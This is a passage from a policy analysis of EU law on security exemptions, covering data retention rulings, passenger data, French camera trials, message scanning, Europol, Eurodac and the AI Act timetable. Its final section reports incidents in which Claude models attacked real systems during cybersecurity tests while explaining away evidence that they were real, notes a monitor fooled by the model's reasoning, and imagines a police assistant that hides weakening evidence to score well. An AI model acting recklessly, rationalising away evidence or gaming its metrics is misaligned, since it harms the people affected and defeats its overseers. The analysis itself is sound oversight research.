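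The Court then refused to extend the exception to serious crime. Graham Dwyer, convicted of murder in Ireland in 2015 partly on the basis of his phone data, challenged the law under which his phone company had stored the data. In April 2022 the Court held that even murder cannot be treated like a threat to national security, and that police investigating serious crimes unrelated to national security may not use data that companies stored because of such a threat. Later that year it rejected a German law with much shorter storage periods, ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data.

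The time limit has proved weak in France. After the 2020 judgment, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that France faced a serious threat. In October 2021 the prime minister ordered companies to store all traffic and location data for a year, and the government renewed the order in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each renewal rests on a new assessment of the threat, as the Court requires, but companies have stored their customers' data without a break. The Court warned that such storage must not become systematic, but it set no maximum number of renewals.

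The *Hadopi* judgment concerned a much smaller offence. Hadopi was a French authority that sent warnings to people whose internet connections had been used to share films and music illegally. Copyright organisations gave it the IP addresses that identified the connections, and internet companies supplied the subscribers' names. In 2020 the Court had allowed blanket storage of IP addresses only for serious crime and national security. In April 2024 it allowed such storage for crime in general, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can build a profile from them. The Court was concerned that some online offences might otherwise go entirely unpunished.

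The authority could look up names without prior approval for its first two warnings. It needed approval from a court or independent body before a third, when it could link a person to a series of titles that might reveal, for example, his political views or sexual orientation. This approval could not be fully automated. An independent body also had to check the system regularly for reliability and false positives.

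Since 2014, the Court has refused to allow blanket storage of traffic and location data to fight crime. It relaxed the limit for national security in 2020 and for IP addresses in 2020 and 2024. The 2024 change, in *Hadopi*, is easier to defend than it looks, because identifying the person behind an IP address reveals far less than a year of their location data. But its main safeguard depends on thousands of companies keeping data technically separate, which few regulators have the staff to check.

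### Air passenger data

Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send the booking data of every passenger entering or leaving the EU to a special unit in each member state. The data cover 19 categories, including names, payment details and travel companions. Software compares them with police databases and with criteria that describe how terrorists or serious criminals tend to travel. Belgium extended the system to flights within the EU and to trains, buses and ferries, and let its intelligence services use the data for their own monitoring. The human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law.

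In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*). Under the judgment, states may process data on all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise they must limit processing to particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which there is evidence of a need. The Court also ruled out separate use of the data by the intelligence services, because the directive's list of permitted purposes is exhaustive. After six months, states may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

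The Court banned self-learning systems because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The ban also covers systems that change only the weight of each criterion without human review, but it does not clearly rule out every use of machine learning. A unit could train a model, freeze it and approve it, as French administrative law allows, if its staff could still explain each match. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) report in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion. The AI Act permits self-learning systems in policing, but it does not affect data protection law, so the Court's limits probably still apply.

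In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that staff rejected at least five out of every six of the software's matches when they checked them in 2018 and 2019. According to a 2020 European Commission review, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and staff passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities. For every million passengers, that means 5,900 matches, of which staff dropped about 4,800. The other 1,100 people had only attracted enough suspicion for a closer look, so the figures do not show how many of them had done anything wrong.

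For this reason, the Court made human review a strict condition. Staff must check every match individually, using clear criteria that help them spot discrimination as well as errors. The criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as incriminating ones. Staff may pass a match on only if they find a reasonable suspicion, and they must record their checks so that supervisors and courts can examine them.

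Wernick and colleagues think that this does not solve the underlying problem, which also affects watchlist cameras at airports. The people the authorities are looking for are so rare that most matches are false. They cite an estimate of 500,000 false matches a year in the EU at 99.9% accuracy, and removing bias from the software would not change that. They say the Court left this problem unaddressed. That is a little harsh, since the Court cited the error rate and required review because of it. But it set no maximum error rate and did not define what counts as a correct match. A system that wrongly flagged twice as many people could therefore comply with the judgment if a state hired enough staff to check the matches.

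The study also asked 1,550 adults in Finland how many false matches they would accept for the sake of safety. Their answers implied a tolerable rate of 14.7% of travellers for flights and 9.7% for ferries, far above the software's actual rate. The study attributes this partly to Finns' high trust in the authorities and raises the possibility that people underestimate harm to others. The result suggests that public opinion is unlikely to force a stricter limit, at least in Finland. Travellers stopped repeatedly because they share a name with a suspect might answer differently.

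### What courts can restore

Courts have restored a good deal of protection in security cases, and they can sometimes do so at once. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that a national judge who finds a blanket storage law incompatible with EU law may not keep it in force temporarily. The English courts, by contrast, let the immigration exemption stay in force while the Home Office repaired it. Courts can also limit secrecy. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that Britain could not exclude a dual French and Algerian national on security grounds without telling him at least the essence of the reasons.

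A ruling that data was stored unlawfully does not necessarily help the person who brought the case. National law mostly determines whether a criminal court may use unlawfully stored data as evidence. EU law requires the court to disregard it only if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. Dwyer therefore won his argument about data retention, but the Irish Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in 2024 and his conviction stood.

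Governments also have to act on a judgment. The passenger data directive remains in force with its old wording because the Court did not strike it down, so officials must read it together with a long judgment to know what it allows. A German court found the federal police's processing of passenger data unlawful in December 2022. The Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023, almost seven years after parliament passed it. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board was still urging member states to adapt their laws and practice. EU lawmakers did take the ruling into account in a new regulation on passengers' identity data, which covers flights within the EU only if a state has selected them.

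Few people can start such a case, because they do not know that a security agency holds their data. For 14 years, British phone customers could not object to orders they had not been told about. AI may make this worse because, as Statewatch's *Cop out* observes, its development for security purposes is largely hidden from the public. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that they were watched. Some countries also let associations sue, so Ligue des droits humains could challenge the Belgian law in the public interest. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* treats that case as an example of strategic litigation. Individuals and campaign groups can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly before the EU courts in Luxembourg, so they usually depend on a national court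 to refer the question.

The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves even a willing court with fewer duties to enforce and less evidence to examine. Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence service's AI system cannot complain that its developer skipped bias tests, because the Act did not require them. She can argue that the exclusion does not apply because the tool also served police work, or she can rely on data protection law or human rights. If she succeeds, the court can order the service to delete her data or pay compensation. But unless national law required the service to keep technical records, the judge may be unable to find out why the system flagged her or whether it is making the same mistake about others.

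## How do exemptions change over time?

Governments that lost in the Court of Justice over data retention kept returning with new arguments, and the Court partly relaxed its position in 2020 and 2024. Most exemptions change without a court case, when a parliament renews a trial, approves what an agency has already been doing, gives a database another purpose or postpones a deadline. Critics tend to call all of this erosion, though some of it results from ordinary bargaining or delays.

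The term "erosion" is useful only if it means a measurable loss of a safeguard, for the same kind of system, between two dates. This loss can occur without a change in the text of a law if authorities apply the safeguard less often, its supervisor loses staff or powers, or courts stop offering a remedy. For example, French law still allows the government to order blanket storage of phone data only for a limited time, but the government has kept renewing the order since 2021.

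### Why the starting date matters

Companies such as Google and Meta search some of their users' private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Until 20 December 2020, only the GDPR governed this scanning. The next day, a wider legal definition brought messaging and webmail under the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications, and the scanning no longer had a legal basis. In July 2021, EU legislators passed a temporary derogation that let companies scan again, under conditions.

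Users had more safeguards in 2022 than in 2019, because companies now had to publish their error rates and have a person confirm newly found material before reporting it. Compared with January 2021, however, users had lost a confidentiality protection that had lasted about seven months. In a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), legislators denied that companies' earlier habit of scanning can by itself justify limiting a fundamental right.

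Drafts make poor starting points for measuring how exemptions change, because their provisions were never law. In June 2023, for example, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the final AI Act has three exceptions.

### Theories of gradual change

In 2004 the American political scientist Jacob Hacker asked how Americans' protection against illness and old age could shrink when Congress had repealed none of the main programmes. Employers had cut back health insurance and pensions, and opponents of a larger state had blocked any response. Hacker called this drift. A year later Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen placed it among several forms of slow change in the institutions of rich economies. Four of them also describe what happens to legal safeguards:

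- **Displacement:** a new rule pushes out an old one.
- **Layering:** legislators leave the old rule alone and add others beside it, until the additions matter more than the original.
- **Drift:** the rule stays the same while the world changes, so it protects people less.
- **Conversion:** people put an existing rule or institution to a new use.

Thelen and James Mahoney later suggested when to expect each form. Where many players can block a change, opponents of a rule can rarely repeal it, so they add to it or let it become outdated. The EU has many such players, since a new law normally needs a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Slow change can also add protection, as the AI Act does as a layer on top of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED).

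Function creep is a narrower idea. Privacy campaigners had used the term loosely for years before the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops tried to define it in 2021. He meant a change in what a data system properly does that transforms the system almost unnoticed and is therefore open to dispute. On a strict reading, this excludes a database that merely gets bigger. It also excludes one that a parliament transforms after a full public debate, even if the change affects the people in it in the same way.

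### Renewal: the French cameras

In May 2023 France passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that let the police and transport operators test software on live camera footage. The software looks for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a crowd surge or a person lying on the ground, and alerts an operator. The law does not allow it to use facial recognition. In 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had taken the view that the police needed a law to use such software, so their use of it was prohibited, at least on paper, until the law passed. The trial covered sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk, and was to end in March 2025, about six months after the Games.

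Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police prefect, called for an extension of the trial in September 2024, before its evaluation committee had reported. The committee found in January 2025 that the software did fairly well at noticing people in forbidden areas and poorly at spotting abandoned luggage. Parliament first attached an extension to a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had too little to do with the original bill. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to 2027. In the summer of 2026 the RIPOST law, which Nuñez promoted as interior minister, extended it again to 2030.

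According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the 2026 law also lets police use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether or not an event is taking place. A minister will list these places. An authorisation used to last a few weeks but can now last three months, and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. The group, which campaigns against the cameras, expects near-permanent surveillance. Whether that happens will depend on the minister's list and on how strictly prefects and courts judge a threat, but prefects have already accepted Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches as sufficiently risky.

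Parliament did refuse one extension. The committee that settled the final text left out a member's amendment to legalise similar software that watches shoppers in supermarkets. The refusal may have little practical effect, because La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use such software anyway, although the CNIL and the Council of State consider it illegal. The same law lets the police keep data from number-plate cameras for a year and consult it outside a judicial investigation.

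French legislators widened a power while they were still supposed to be testing it, as they did with the scraping of online platforms for tax purposes. None of these laws specified a result that would end the experiment, though an experiment needs one.

### Renewal after a lapse: scanning private messages

The 2021 derogation for message scanning was supposed to last three years, until a permanent law replaced it. The Commission proposed that law in May 2022, but Parliament and the governments could not agree on it. They extended the derogation to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years.

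This time Parliament voted to amend the extension, by 458 to 103 on 11 March (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The governments wanted the text unchanged. Talks broke down five days later because members of Parliament insisted on changing the scope (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026), and the derogation expired. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, had warned of serious harm to investigations (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). Children's organisations called the lapse irresponsible.

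In July the governments sent Parliament a new regulation to the same effect for a second reading. At that stage their text becomes law unless an absolute majority of all members, currently 360, votes to reject or amend it, so an absence in effect counts as support. Most members who voted on 9 July opposed the renewal, but they fell short of 360, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), a Danish newspaper report. An amendment, described in the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), did get at least 360 votes, and the governments accepted it on 23 July. The derogation now runs until April 2028.

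The amendment excludes from the derogation all messages to which end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", a company could scan a picture on the user's phone just before encrypting it. The derogation therefore covers ordinary webmail but not services that encrypt everything by default.

Users of encrypted services have more protection than under the 2021 version, but the time limit has been less effective. A measure meant for three years will have run for well over six by April 2028, with a gap of less than four months. The gap arose only because the power ended in March after a failure to agree, and it closed in July because a vote did not reach 360.

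Temporary measures do sometimes end. EU legislators introduced the COVID certificate in 2021 for one year, renewed it once and let it expire in June 2023, after the emergency had ended. Nobody expects child abuse or terrorism to end by a given date, so whether temporary measures against them expire depends almost entirely on whether someone is willing to refuse the next extension.

### Legalisation after the fact: Europol's data

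National police forces send Europol huge datasets, such as the contents of seized phones and servers, and ask it to look for links. Under the Europol regulation of 2016, the agency could process data only on certain categories of people, mainly suspects, convicted criminals, witnesses, victims and their contacts. Nobody yet knew who in a raw dataset belonged to which category. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the agency, opened an inquiry in 2019 and found that Europol was storing such data for years without sorting them. The *Guardian* put the total at four petabytes or more.

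On 3 January 2022 the Supervisor ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and delete whatever it had not sorted by then. It gave the agency a year to sort the data it already held. Europol objected that complex investigations often take longer than six months, which seems plausible for a case built on millions of intercepted messages.

An amended Europol regulation came into force on 28 June 2022, soon after the order began to take effect. It gives Europol 18 months to sort a dataset, or up to three years in justified cases. Wahl's *General Court* (2023) explains that two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had sent before the change. Europol could therefore keep data that it had been ordered to sort or delete.

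The Supervisor sued in September 2022 to have both provisions annulled. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, it argued that they undermined its own independence and legal certainty for the people concerned. Its concern about independence is reasonable, because a legislature that can cancel a regulator's orders while they are in force could also cancel later ones.

A year later the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the provisions were lawful, because they did not directly affect the Supervisor's own legal situation (Court of Justice of the EU, *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22*, 2023). Member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law without showing such an effect, but the Supervisor may not. The Supervisor appealed, and in May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended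 that the Court allow the appeal and send the case back (Riehle, *AG*). By then, nearly three years after the law took effect, no court had considered whether legislators may legalise unlawfully stored data in this way.

The people in the datasets were even less able to complain, because someone whose number appears in a stranger's seized phone is unlikely to find out.

### New purposes: Eurodac

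Eurodac is the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Legislators created it in 2000 to show which country was responsible for an asylum claim, usually the one where the person first entered the EU. The original regulation allowed no other use, and legislators have since rewritten it twice.

| | 2000 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Finding the country responsible for an asylum claim | Also police searches about terrorism and serious crime | Also controlling irregular migration, resettlement, and support for visa and ETIAS checks |
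| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage after an irregular border crossing | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |

Eurodac did not contain names until its latest version. Since June 2026 the rules have required names, nationalities and details of identity documents, so that officials can follow a person through the system.

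Governments had reasons for each step. Police investigating a terrorist attack might have a fingerprint that matches nobody in their own files, and the 2013 version lets them search Eurodac, but only after trying other databases. Facial images help when a person's fingertips are too damaged to read. Registering children from the age of six should make it easier to trace those who go missing from reception centres. The 2013 version even shortened one storage period.

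In 2012 the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that having collected data for one purpose does not by itself justify using them for another, particularly when asylum seekers would face police searches that other people do not. The objection is strongest for people already in the database. The original rules blocked the records of anyone who received refugee status. The 2013 rules unblocked those records from July 2015 and let police search them for three years after the person had received protection. A refugee who gave fingerprints for an asylum claim in 2010 could not avoid this.

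Eurodac combines two of Streeck and Thelen's forms, layering and conversion. Legislators kept the original purpose and added others until the asylum index had become a general migration database. Eurodac fits Koops's definition less neatly, because Parliament and the governments voted on every change in public and specialists noticed. The people who gave their fingerprints may not have noticed.

### Delay: the AI Act timetable

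An exemption can grow even when the safeguards' requirements stay the same. In July 2026, for example, legislators postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The dates are in Articles 111 and 113 of the Act.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 text | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; new bans on AI-generated child abuse and non-consensual sexual images from 2 December 2026 |
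| Duties for listed uses (Annex III), such as policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI components of large EU databases in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

The official reasons for the amendment were practical, and both were true. Technical standards, which tell developers how to meet the requirements, were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the requirements. Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* criticises the amendment as a mostly cosmetic change that gave Brussels more time. The amendment also made some substantive changes, such as moving machinery to its own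 sector law.

The third and fourth rows interact with the second, even though one of them did not move. A system counts as existing if someone placed it on the market or put it into service before the high-risk duties started to apply, so when that start date moved, the cut-off moved with it. For example, suppose a police force buys face-matching software for recorded footage in October 2026, and the product is new on the market.

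1. The bans in Article 5 already apply, but they do not cover searches of recorded footage.
2. The software is high-risk under Annex III, so its duties start on 2 December 2027.
3. The force had the software before that date, so the duties do not apply then unless the developer significantly changes the design from that date on.
4. Because the software is for a public authority, developer and police must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

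The force therefore has until 2 August 2030 to comply, almost four years after the purchase. Under the 2024 text, the software would have had to comply from the day it went on sale, because that day fell after 2 August 2026. If the force had bought it in March 2026, the deadline would be 2 August 2030 under either version. The 16-month postponement therefore gives some police systems nearly four more years to comply. The Law Enforcement Directive applies throughout.

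A recital extends the rule further by applying the grace period to a type and model of system rather than to each copy, so eligibility depends on when the first unit went on sale. A police force that buys the same software in 2029, with the same design, could still wait until August 2030 to comply.

Two things limit the harm from the grace period. First, developers update software often, and a significant update to the design after December 2027 would end the grace period early. However, this also gives a police force a reason to keep using an old face-matching model when a more accurate one is available, which is probably not what the legislators wanted. Second, public authorities have a final date for compliance, whereas a private company with an existing high-risk system never has to comply if nobody significantly changes it.

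This is closest to what Hacker calls drift. The rules police must currently follow date from 2016, and forces can keep buying new kinds of software under them for longer than legislators planned in 2024.

### Movements in the other direction

Over a longer period, EU law has also come to cover more police data. Before the LED, the main EU instrument was a 2008 framework decision that covered only data that police forces exchanged across borders. Bulgarian law and Council of Europe rules governed files that never left Bulgaria. Since 2018, the LED has covered such files too. The Court's rulings on Bulgarian fingerprints and DNA concerned records of this kind, so under the 2008 law the Bulgarian courts would have had no EU standard to ask the Court about.

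For police AI, the AI Act introduced the first EU ban on tools that predict crime from a personality profile and the first EU requirement that developers test their systems for bias. The ban took effect in 2025, but the testing duty is not yet in force, so for now the Act adds less protection than its text suggests.

Legislators have also resisted some cuts to safeguards. The AI Act requires developers to register listed systems even when they have judged them not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty, but Parliament and the governments kept it because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They only shortened the form, so developers no longer have to summarise why they think the system is exempt or list the countries where they sell it. Entries for police tools go into the non-public part of the database, where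 the supervisor can still see which developers have judged their own systems exempt.

Whether the result is a gain or a loss also depends on the starting date. It keeps a safeguard that the Commission's proposal would have removed, but the safeguard is slightly weaker than in the 2024 text, since anyone who doubts a developer's claim must now ask the authority to demand the reasoning.

### Are carve-outs the price of a general rule?

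Defenders of the exemptions can explain them as a result of how EU laws are passed, rather than as erosion. Most EU laws need the votes of at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, and interior ministers have influence in every government. On this account, governments accept a general safeguard only if their police and intelligence services get an exception, so without exceptions there would be no rule.

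If an exemption is part of a bargain, it should appear together with the general rule, and people should be better protected afterwards than before. It should not grow later unless the other side gets something in exchange. An exemption that expands after the general rule is in place, with nothing given in return, would instead suggest erosion.

The origins of the exemptions fit the bargaining account well. In 2007 governments attached a declaration to the Lisbon Treaty stating that police cooperation might need its own data protection rules, and in 2012 the Commission proposed two laws, which became the GDPR and the LED. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act excluded military systems but had no general exclusion for national security. Governments added one in their negotiating position of December 2022, while Parliament asked for stricter bans. The final text contains the exclusion and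 also requires impact assessments by public authorities and court approval for live facial recognition. Governments plainly thought their exceptions were worth fighting for, though nobody can prove they would have voted the Act down without them.

The later history is less kind to it.

| Case | Dates compared | Best fit | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cameras | 2023 and 2026 | Erosion | Looser limits on place and duration, with no new safeguard reported in return |
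| Message scanning | 2021 and 2026 | Bargaining | Parliament traded a longer term for the exclusion of encrypted messages |
| Europol's data | January and June 2022 | Erosion | Legislators overrode an order that enforced the existing rules |
| Eurodac | 2000 and 2024 | Erosion | More purposes, younger children and longer storage for the same database |
| AI Act timetable | 2024 and 2026 | Neither | The postponement covers every listed use and takes away no duty already in force |
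| LED and AI Act police rules | 2008 and 2024 | Bargaining | A weaker regime than the general one, but more than existed before |

Europol is the hardest of these to classify. The 2022 amendment could be called an exchange, because it also gave the agency a fundamental rights officer and widened the Supervisor's powers over it. But those gains concern future work, and the people whose data Europol was about to delete lost that protection and got nothing in return.

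Eurodac shows that the two explanations can both be true. The 2024 version was one of about ten laws in a pact on migration and asylum, and the law passed because border states and inland states were bargaining over who looks after new arrivals. Asylum seekers took no part in the negotiation, and the result is still a measurable loss for them. The reverse happened with the British immigration exemption, where a safeguard grew because campaigners could take the government to court.

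Six cases are too few to show how often exemptions grow, especially since campaign groups and journalists write about powers that return and seldom about those that expire. The cases do suggest where to look for growth, since in both the Europol and French cases the people who wanted the wider power were already using it.

The AI Act's timetable, now in the "neither" row, could still become a case of erosion. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties once, for reasons that should no longer apply when the standards are ready. The 2 August 2030 deadline for existing police systems does not depend on those standards. By then, police forces will have had six years since the Act's adoption to prepare, and a second postponement for them alone would be erosion in the same sense as in the case of the French cameras.

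## What protection would remain if a misaligned system were used in an exempt sector?

The AI Act's main duties may not apply to some police systems until August 2030, and they never apply to intelligence services. The harms described so far came from ordinary faults, such as a false face match or a risk score that singled out foreign parents. A misaligned system, which pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, is harder to deal with because it can pass its tests and then behave differently in use.

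### What misalignment adds to error and bias

A face-matching tool that wrongly flags one traveller in a thousand during a large, realistic test will probably have a similar error rate at the airport. Testers can also find bias by comparing results for different groups. Both methods assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

Recent incidents show how that assumption can fail. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It at first considered them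 closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated.

The fuller analysis also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and for pursuing their task even where this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. For the worst case, researchers re-ran the model from various points in the record and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

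Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents and no attempt to hide anything. The testers had asked the models to attack a target and had switched off the usual safeguards, so the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the worst case, the original model took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

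None of these cases involved a public authority, and most AI tools in tax offices, police forces and border agencies only score people or match faces. Such tools can be misaligned in a weaker sense. For example, a tax model trained on past audits predicts what officials used to find, which is not quite the same as who owes tax. Assistants built on general-purpose models are more like the systems in the incidents, because they can open files, search databases and draft decisions.

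### What remains in each sector

The table compares an ordinary high-risk system, such as one that assesses housing benefit claims, with typical AI tools in four other sectors. It covers only EU law, as it will stand once the high-risk duties apply. "Full" means the sector gets the same safeguard as everyone else, however strong or weak that safeguard is.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | Ordinary administration | Tax | Police | Migration | National security |
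|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Inside | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Absent |
| Logging | Inside | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Absent |
| Human oversight | Inside | Full | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Absent |
| Impact assessment | Inside | Full | Reduced | Full | Full | Absent |
| Registration | Outside | Full | Absent | Reduced | Reduced | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Outside | Full | Absent | Reduced | Full | Absent |
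| Outside supervision | Outside | Full | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Absent |
| Individual remedy | Outside | Full | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Absent |

In policing and migration, the safeguards that the authority and its supplier operate themselves mostly remain, except that national law may drop the requirement for a second person to confirm a face match. The police and migration exemptions mostly affect the safeguards that let outsiders find out what is happening. The public cannot see the register, only cleared staff may read the documentation of systems that the authorities build themselves, and people may learn little about their own files.

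Incident reporting also has an exception for the police. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law, within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died. An authority that notices an incident must tell both the developer and the regulator. But the police may leave out sensitive operational data, meaning details of police work that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. The developer's duty to monitor its product after sale does not cover such data either, so it may never learn that its software helped to name the wrong suspect. The exception also applies to border guards with police powers, but not to ordinary migration offices.

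In tax, by contrast, most scoring is not high-risk, so the AI Act's internal duties do not apply to it. Taxpayers can still complain to the data protection authority, exercise their right to object and go to court. The GDPR's impact assessment requirement also remains, but its duty to report data breaches covers only security lapses, so a wrong score does not trigger it.

National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to tools used only for national security. The table's national security column, which covers only these tools, is empty because the table leaves out both sources of law.

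Many of the "full" entries do not yet apply. The Act's application to the EU's large policing and migration databases is delayed, but its bans already cover them, and the regular evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account. Statewatch's description of the delay as a total exemption until 2030 is therefore too strong.

### Which safeguards would notice

Suppose a police force uses an AI assistant that summarises case files and rates the evidence in them, which makes it high-risk. The force judges the assistant by the hours it saves and how often prosecutors accept a file. If the assistant learned in training to leave out evidence that weakens a case, because decisive summaries scored better, it will do well on both measures.

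The internal safeguards would probably fail to detect this. The developer must test the assistant against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it chooses them itself, and they may resemble the force's own. Its risk management needs to cover only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The logs record what the assistant did, and an officer who reads only the summary because she has no time for the file cannot see what the summary leaves out.

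A defence lawyer with access to the whole file might notice a problem, as might a regulator who compared a sample of summaries with the originals. An equality body that cannot tell from the documents whether the assistant discriminates can ask the regulator to arrange technical tests. Article 82 also lets the regulator act against a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers people's rights, which suits this case well. Outside scrutiny is therefore more likely than internal checks to detect a problem in a system that performs well on the authority's own measures, but the police exemptions reduce that scrutiny.

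External oversight still depends on internal safeguards, because a regulator has nothing to compare if the police force kept no logs. The regulator also has to look beyond the force's own paperwork, which would only repeat the system's good results.

The Claude incidents support both points. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Its first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 test records and relied on an AI agent, missed the fourth case. Staff found that case in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that has agreed to investigate the incidents. But the company then scanned about 481 million records for further cases, which few regulators could do.

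Outside reviewers also depend on the terms of their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A police regulator is in a stronger legal position because the force cannot veto its findings. Like METR, though, it may have to ask the public to trust conclusions based on evidence it cannot publish.

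### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Human oversight is the internal safeguard that lawmakers rely on most, so it matters how well reviewers do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. According to the European Commission, whose research centre carried out the study, participants were equally likely to follow either system.

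The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same research centre, reported in an earlier summary that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible, since people who pay little attention to advice will not notice whether it is fair. However, the participants were not public officials, and an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a real caseload.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt claims that creditors win because the debtor did not respond. Reviewers must decide whether the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off. But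 the tool was meant to help reviewers check documents, and those documents contained the answers.

Reviewers do worse when they supervise a system that does the work itself. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents that planned and ran laboratory measurements. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. Some of these catches were valuable. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and the agents then found and corrected the cause. Three experiments in one laboratory are limited evidence, and the other agents also caught many errors.

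Reviewers also cannot catch errors in outputs they never see. Many offices pass only some of a system's outputs to staff, often those where the system seems uncertain, so confident errors may never reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, concludes that oversight depends partly on this routing, not just on appointing competent people. The study tested only one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers.

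Evidence on human oversight is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research either uses artificial checking tasks or remains conceptual. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine before the AI Act was final reported that child welfare experts in the UK had corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Act as passed does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

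Misalignment makes the task harder, because the system may give a persuasive reason for what it did. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads the records afterwards would have caught the incidents. In the worst case, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written that it had done harm. A police force could therefore have some reviewers judge an output against the evidence before seeing the system's explanation, and have others read the explanation too.

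### Duties that come with the model

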